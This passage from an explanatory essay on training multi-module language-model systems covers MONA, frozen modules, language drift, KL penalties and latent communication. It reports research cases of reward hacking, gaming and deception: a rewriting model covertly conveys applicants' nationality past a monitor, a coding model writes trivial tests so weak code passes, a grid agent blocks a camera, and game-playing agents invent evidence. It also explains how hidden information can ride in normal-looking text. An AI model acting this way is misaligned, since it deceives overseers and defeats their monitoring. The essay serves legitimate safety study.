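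These experiments show that developers can train both sides without the process breaking down, but Moonshot may still have been right about its own system. WideSeek-R1 has four billion weights and K2.5 has about a trillion, and neither experiment tested joint training at K2.5's scale.

### Withholding later rewards

A developer can also keep all the weights trainable but stop earlier steps from learning from later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

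Their concern was multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits step $i$ with its own reward and those of all later steps, while MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+r_{i+1}+\dots+r_T\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: } r_i+a_i$$

The approval $a_i$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognizes as useful. This is close to Christiano's preference for rewarding each action according to an overseer's judgement.

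One of the three experiments used a two-step text pipeline. A language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers created synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The rewriting step could therefore increase the reward for the loan decision by conveying nationality without mentioning it.

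With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. For a Welsh teacher, it described a $5,000 loan as small compared with the applicant's income, but for an otherwise identical English teacher, it added that the loan was still significant because so little income was left over. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply reduced the accuracy of the decisions.

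With MONA, the rewriting step's only reward was the monitor's verdict. Changing the nationality no longer affected the decisions, and the score was about as high as possible without that information. Both versions passed English text between the same two steps. The later reward reached the rewriting step only in the version without MONA, because the researchers changed which rewards counted.

In the programming experiment, the model first wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. Ordinary training produced correct but very simple tests, sometimes all with the same expected output, so poor code could pass. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

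In the other experiment, an agent on a small grid was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. The agent gained 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one box.

### What does this protection cost?

Farquhar and colleagues point out that, almost by definition, MONA will earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, which optimizes that reward directly. In these experiments the lost reward came from cheating, so losing it was an advantage. Elsewhere, some of it might come from good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a mistake, but it turned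 out to be excellent. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have discouraged it.

The grid experiment shows part of this trade-off. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed credit for several later steps to do the task well, but giving it credit for more steps also made it more likely to block the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. They do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could usually detect and correct. MONA also has no effect on cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that simply returned the expected answer to each test.

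### Learning a frozen partner's habits

Freezing a module stops it from adapting, but its partner can still adapt to it. The partner's training favours whatever messages get good results from the frozen module, including messages that work only because of a flaw in that module. An orchestrator might usefully learn that a sub-agent handles short assignments better than long ones. But if the sub-agent tends to stop searching too early, the orchestrator might learn to send every question to three copies of it, which would waste computing time after an engineer installed a better sub-agent.

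Another test with the loan applications shows how a frozen module's flaws can become part of a strategy. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with an automatic method, in which a frozen model read the rewritten application and made the loan decision. The rewriting step received the result as its approval. It learned to convey nationality through a positive or negative tone, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. The frozen model already reacted to favourable wording, so the trained step could exploit that reaction without the frozen model learning a code.

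When both steps learned together, the rewriting step first used a method that needed little coordination with the decision step, and later found a better one that did need coordination. Freezing one step therefore limits the available strategies, because that step can't learn its half of a new code, but the final result still influences the other step's training.

The Kimi Team trained K2.5's orchestrator with small sub-agents before moving to larger ones. They did this to save computation, but changing the sub-agents could also make an orchestrator less dependent on the quirks of any one of them. They didn't report a test of this.

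### Ways around a freeze

A freeze applies to one copy of a module during one training run. If an orchestrator and its sub-agents started from the same base model, a developer may later install the orchestrator's newly trained weights in both roles. This changes the sub-agents even though they were frozen during training. The orchestrator may then have to work with sub-agents that behave differently from the ones it trained with. Wu, Liu and colleagues warn about this in their criticism of K2.5's method.

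The Kimi Team says the sub-agents in its tests were based on K2.5, but not whether they used the final weights. If a developer alternated between training the orchestrator and copying its weights to the sub-agents, they could adapt to each other, much as modules trained in turns do.

A module with fixed weights can still behave differently if its instructions change. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes an orchestrator that chooses each sub-agent's instructions, background information, tools and underlying model. Learning from examples placed in its prompt improved the orchestrator's results on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, by 3.03% and reduced the average cost by 18.5%. The orchestrator learned to use the sub-agents differently without training their weights.

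Developers can produce the same effect by hand. Suppose an engineer writes eight versions of a frozen sub-agent's prompt, runs the whole system with each, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the versions' true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the tests are accurate, the winner will be about 2.8 points above the average version. The engineer has optimized the sub-agent for the final result without calculating a gradient. The same is true of choosing between saved checkpoints or suppliers' models in this way.

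Developers could also weaken MONA by trying several approval rules and keeping the one that leads to the best final score. The later reward would then influence the earlier step, even if the overseer judges each step without seeing its outcome. To keep a module separate from the final result, developers would have to choose its weights, prompt and training rules using tests of that module alone.

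## What happens to the messages when modules are trained together?

Training signals can cross a text interface, and engineers might want one because people can read the messages. But joint training optimizes the final grade, which doesn't measure whether a person would understand them. The messages can therefore drift away from their ordinary meaning during training, which is called language drift.

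### Why the reward doesn't protect meaning

The sender's reward depends on what the receiver does, so training reinforces any wording that gets the right response, whether or not a person would read it the same way.

Suppose one module reports whether a room is hot or cold, and another turns on the cooling or the heating. If both modules swap the two words, the sender writes "cold" for a hot room, the receiver still cools it, and every reward stays the same. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a general version of this for two models that communicate in English. If the sender consistently relabels its messages and the receiver undoes the change, the score is identical, so a good score can't show that the words have kept their meaning.

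The proof doesn't show how often this happens. Pretrained modules start with the ordinary meanings of the words, and a module loses reward if it swaps the words while the other doesn't. Something has to make the meanings drift, such as an odd phrasing that works slightly better, or a chance change in the sender's wording that the receiver learns to follow.

A frozen receiver still responds to each word as it did before, so words cannot swap meanings. The sender can still drift towards wording that suits the receiver. *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018) found this drift in a query writer trained on the answers of a fixed question-answering system. One quiz clue, with its minor words removed, was "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". The query writer turned this into "Who influenced count wrote war?" before reinforcement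 learning and "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" afterwards.

The trained writer began 99.8% of its top queries with "What is name". The queries' average length rose from 6.3 words to 11.9, and they repeated words more often, which could help the answering system match them to a passage. The writer also changed "dense" to "densey", which the system could still use because it processed words character by character. These queries scored only about 2% better than the original clues. Buck and colleagues suspect that the answering system mainly matched patterns, so training didn't reward the writer for keeping its queries grammatical.

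### Negotiators and translators

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained two models to bargain by exchanging messages. The models had to divide some books, hats and balls, which each model valued differently. They were first trained to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then trained with REINFORCE by bargaining with each other. When both models were updated during this second stage, their messages drifted away from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore froze one model and updated the other on human conversations after every four reward updates.

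With these two remedies, the language changed only a little. Perplexity on human messages, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. The trained agent averaged 7.1 points out of 10 against the frozen model, which averaged 4.2. Against people, the trained agent averaged 4.3, slightly less than the 4.7 scored by the model that had only imitated people, because it reached agreement less often. Some of what it learned may have worked only on its training partner.

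Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, let both models learn and measured the drift directly. One model translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. Unlike Havrylov and Titov's agents, which had to invent a code, both models had already learned to translate ordinary sentences. Joint training then rewarded them only for the German. The researchers also had correct English translations, which they used to check the messages. The scores below measure overlap with a correct translation, out of 100:

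| Training after the models had learned to translate | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, rewarded for the German | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both models, with a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both models, with rewards for fluency and for matching a picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training both models instead of only the second raised the German score by about 2 points and lowered the English score by almost 15. For a sentence about an old man in a black jacket, the English message ended with the word "table" six times in a row, yet the German was nearly right. In one run, the first model wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 cases. No training example linked the two words, so the models must have developed the new meaning together.

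The fluency reward came from a separate language model that scored how much each message looked like English. This reward restored much of the grammar but didn't measure meaning. Lee, Cho and Kiela point out that a message like "democracy is a political system" could earn a high reward even if it stood for two elephants and a lion. So they added a reward for messages that matched a photograph of the scene. With this reward and a fluency model trained on picture captions, the English score recovered to 26.24, close to where it started.

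The same gap affects attempts to measure drift. *GlossoGen* (2026) scores agents' messages by their perplexity under the older language model GPT-2. This can detect codes and shorthand, but a fluent sentence that no longer means what it appears to mean could still score well.

### Drift in newer language models

Large language models start with a much better command of English than the models of 2019, but training can still pull them away from it. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models to play a version of the game Among Us, in which four crewmates try to identify one imposter. When the training objective put too little pressure on the players to stay near ordinary language, they began to output random tokens after a few rounds of training and stopped improving.

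When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped talking. Only the imposter spoke, so they voted out whoever said anything. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail against an imposter who knew the rule or alongside a crewmate who didn't. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by freezing one crewmate's weights. In the final version, the crewmates accused suspects and cited evidence in English, and they won twice as often as players trained on the game's reward alone. Their sentences kept their ordinary meaning, but some were false, because the crewmates also made up evidence when it helped persuade the others.

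Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied when drift appears. They trained three small models on school mathematics, either by rewarding correct final answers or by having them imitate written solutions, and repeated each kind of training five times. Other models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed the answer it would reach. Poor guesses indicated that the reasoning was hard to follow.

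Reward training made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow than imitation did, with differences of −0.24 and −0.17 on Sullivan and Koller's summary measure. For Qwen the difference was negligible (0.02). Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving its answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. If they are right, a pipeline whose models already do their jobs fairly well should drift less than one that has to learn a new skill. However, they used one set of problems and models of at most 1.5 billion weights, and each model was reading its own text.

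Natural language autoencoders are a closer test because they are two language models joined only by English text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced them at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) to explain activations, the vectors a language model computes as it works. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in English, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description. In the version described in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), GRPO trains the verbalizer to make the reconstruction more accurate, while the reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's descriptions.

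The descriptions remain useful to other readers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a language model had to infer facts such as an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read the descriptions than when it read the essay. But the verbalizer had described this same model's activations, so the model wasn't a fully independent reader.

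Denamganaï tested whether a verbalizer and reconstructor had developed private meanings by replacing the reconstructor with one from a different pair. The reconstructor had to use the verbalizer's description to pick a true account of a conversation from slightly altered ones. For the pair built on Qwen, the outside reconstructor did at least as well as the original. For the pair built on Gemma, the original did better on some versions of the task, so that pair had developed some conventions of its own.

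The forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes another experiment, in which Claude supplied deliberately implausible guesses as descriptions for the first stage of a pair's training, such as saying that a baking recipe was about dogs. According to Denamganaï, the pair reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although readers would judge only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. Joint training didn't correct the descriptions, because the reconstructor could use them as they were.

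Some joint training seems to make messages more informative to others. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, rewarded agents in a simple game for sharing and using information as well as for the final result, then tested them on seven unfamiliar tasks in natural language. The agents revealed more of their private evidence and ignored their teammates less often. These tests don't measure drift directly, since teammates with the same training could share unusual habits.

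### The KL penalty and its cost

The usual way to limit drift is to penalize a model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself. If $p_{\text{ref}}(m)$ is the probability that the copy would send message $m$, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(m)}{p_{\text{ref}}(m)}\right]$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the autoencoders use this penalty to keep the verbalizer's writing style close to what it was before joint training.

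With a fixed receiver, the best policy under this objective multiplies each message's original probability by $e^{r(m)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the query writer originally sends an ordinary query 99% of the time and an odd one 1% of the time, and the odd query earns 0.1 more on average:

| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | How often the trained writer sends the odd query |
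|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% |
| 0.02 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% |

At a penalty strength of 0.1, the writer keeps its ordinary language but gives up almost all of the available gain, while at 0.01 it gets the gain but its language drifts. The penalty applies in the same way whether an unusual query is a private code or a better search phrase, such as the technical term "urban heat island". Sarkar and colleagues had to tune the penalty's strength carefully to keep their players speaking English.

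This penalty is stricter than the fluency reward in the translation experiment. A general language model scores any plausible English sentence highly, while the frozen copy is given the same French sentence as the trained model and would rarely translate "enfant" as "punk". But the penalty applies only to the sender's messages, so a receiver that is also being trained can still change how it responds to the same words.

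Sullivan and Koller prove that, for any limit on drift, loosening it far enough allows a higher maximum reward. This doesn't necessarily mean that the text must become less readable, because their measure of drift covers the final answer as well as the reasoning before it. A model that kept the same reasoning but became more certain of the right answers would count as having drifted. They defend this by arguing that the same reasoning would then lead to a different answer. The proof doesn't show how much a given limit reduces the reward, and they haven't yet tested it experimentally.

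In practice, restricting the messages can lower or raise performance. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for which a penalty on mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance. In the translation experiment, the fluency and picture rewards raised the German score from 24.51 to 27.87. The proof concerns the best possible model, which training rarely finds. A restriction can help by keeping training away from bad solutions, such as the random tokens in Among Us.

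### How much a discrete message can carry

Discreteness does set a firm limit on how much a message can carry. A message of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ can take $V^L$ forms, so it carries at most

$$L\log_2 V\ \text{bits}$$

A five-word query from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold about 78 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, could hold 65,536 bits, equivalent to about 4,200 words from that vocabulary. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of communication between language models, puts the gap between a token and a vector at three to four orders of magnitude. Much of a vector's capacity may hold noise or repetition, so the gap in useful information is probably smaller.

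A private convention can fit well within this limit. In the loan experiment described earlier, one step conveyed an applicant's nationality to the next through its tone. Identifying one of eight nationalities takes three bits. A longer message with 20 places where either of two phrasings would work can carry 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million cases, without changing its apparent meaning. A text log can therefore look normal and still contain information that its readers miss.

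Tightening the token limit makes messages harder to read, because ordinary language uses more words than the information requires. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), agents with a small token budget wrote 2.1% of their messages on science and engineering questions as full text and 48.9% as keywords.

*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked people to pick one of ten flags from a description written by a GPT model. They chose correctly 85% of the time with natural descriptions of up to five words, but 43% of the time with single-word descriptions meant to be efficient. A GPT model picking from the descriptions did better than people in both cases. Nobody had trained these models to communicate with each other, so instructions alone can produce messages that models interpret better than people do.

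### Concept bottlenecks

The best controlled evidence that discrete interfaces help comes from concept bottleneck models, which predict a label in two stages. Given a photograph of a bird, such a model might first predict whether the bird has a red head and a curved beak, then use only those predictions to identify the species. A soft bottleneck passes probabilities to the second stage, such as 0.83 for a red head, while a hard one passes only yes or no.

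Soft scores can carry more than their names suggest. If the first stage gives 0.83 for one species and 0.81 for another, the next stage can tell them apart even though both numbers mean "probably red". *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines this leakage as the information about the label $y$ that the soft scores $\hat c$ add to the hard labels $c$:

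$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If the label is a fair coin toss given the hard concepts, but the soft scores determine it, the leakage is 1 bit.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested nearly this case, using artificial data in which the concepts gave no information about the label. A model with soft concepts still classified the examples accurately, so information about the label must have leaked through the concept scores. Hard concepts, which make the interface discrete, removed the leak, and accuracy fell to near 0.5, the level of guessing.

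Papers disagree about whether hard bottlenecks can leak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that they can't, because the concepts are yes-or-no values and the first stage learns them separately from the final task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may occur whatever form the concepts take, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes hard models that leak through irrelevant concepts. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If leakage means the information soft scores add to hard concept labels, then hard labels can't leak, but a pattern of irrelevant yes-or-no answers could still reveal the final task's label.

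The experiments support only the claim that a small set of fixed symbols, learned separately, blocks information that continuous scores would let through. Joint training through text meets neither condition well. The sender learns from the final task, so the stages are no longer separate, and even a five-word query can carry as much information as 78 yes-or-no concepts.

This protection can also reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting the second stage to the named concepts can make its predictions much worse. If the concept list leaves out something the task needs, the model may depend on the leaked information to be useful.

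### Replacing text with vectors

Some developers avoid the limits of text by letting language models exchange vectors, an approach called latent communication. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), one agent sends the vectors from its last layer, and a small trained adapter prepares them for the receiving agent. Other systems pass the key-value cache, a store of vectors that a model builds up as it processes and generates text. Zhang reports that the latent system LatentMAS gained 14.6% without training.

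Vectors also allow backpropagation through the messages, and *Learning to Communicate* (2026) uses them to work towards training a team of agents end to end. One agent receives a plan as vectors and must write it out in words before commenting on it. People can read this written copy, but it may omit some of what the vectors contained.

These results fit Ngo's argument that developers would replace human-designed interfaces with learned ones that work better. But a higher score doesn't show that the vectors carried useful information. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an audit that separated the effect of receiving any message from the effect of its content. Each effect helped at some model sizes and hurt at others. The drawback is clearer, since a third party can no longer read the exchange. According to *Beyond tokens*, most researchers now favour using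 vectors for intermediate messages between agents and text for final answers and other places where people need to check the work.

Drexler took a similar position in 2023. He agreed with a critic that using human language doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the messages, and he saw strong advantages in replacing words with more expressive vectors. He thought people mainly need to understand the proposals that AI systems produce, and that the models developing and testing those proposals could communicate in ways people can't read. A plan eventually has to specify concrete actions, so it will be at least partly understandable. Evaluators can also favour plans whose explanations stand up to scrutiny.

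He also expected that AI systems could learn to explain one another's messages, whether in words or vectors, but thought it unwise to rely on this. Denamganaï's results support his caution. For Qwen, a language model that read the autoencoders' descriptions closed only 12% of the gap between its score with irrelevant descriptions and a perfect score. For Gemma, it closed about 25%. When it read the conversation instead, it closed 92% to 100%. The descriptions usually identified the right conversation but lost the details needed to tell a true account from a false one.

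The crewmates in Among Us learned to give clear, persuasive reasons for their votes, some of them invented. An evaluator who sees only the final proposal and its explanation therefore needs another way to check the facts, such as the original documents or a test of the proposed action.
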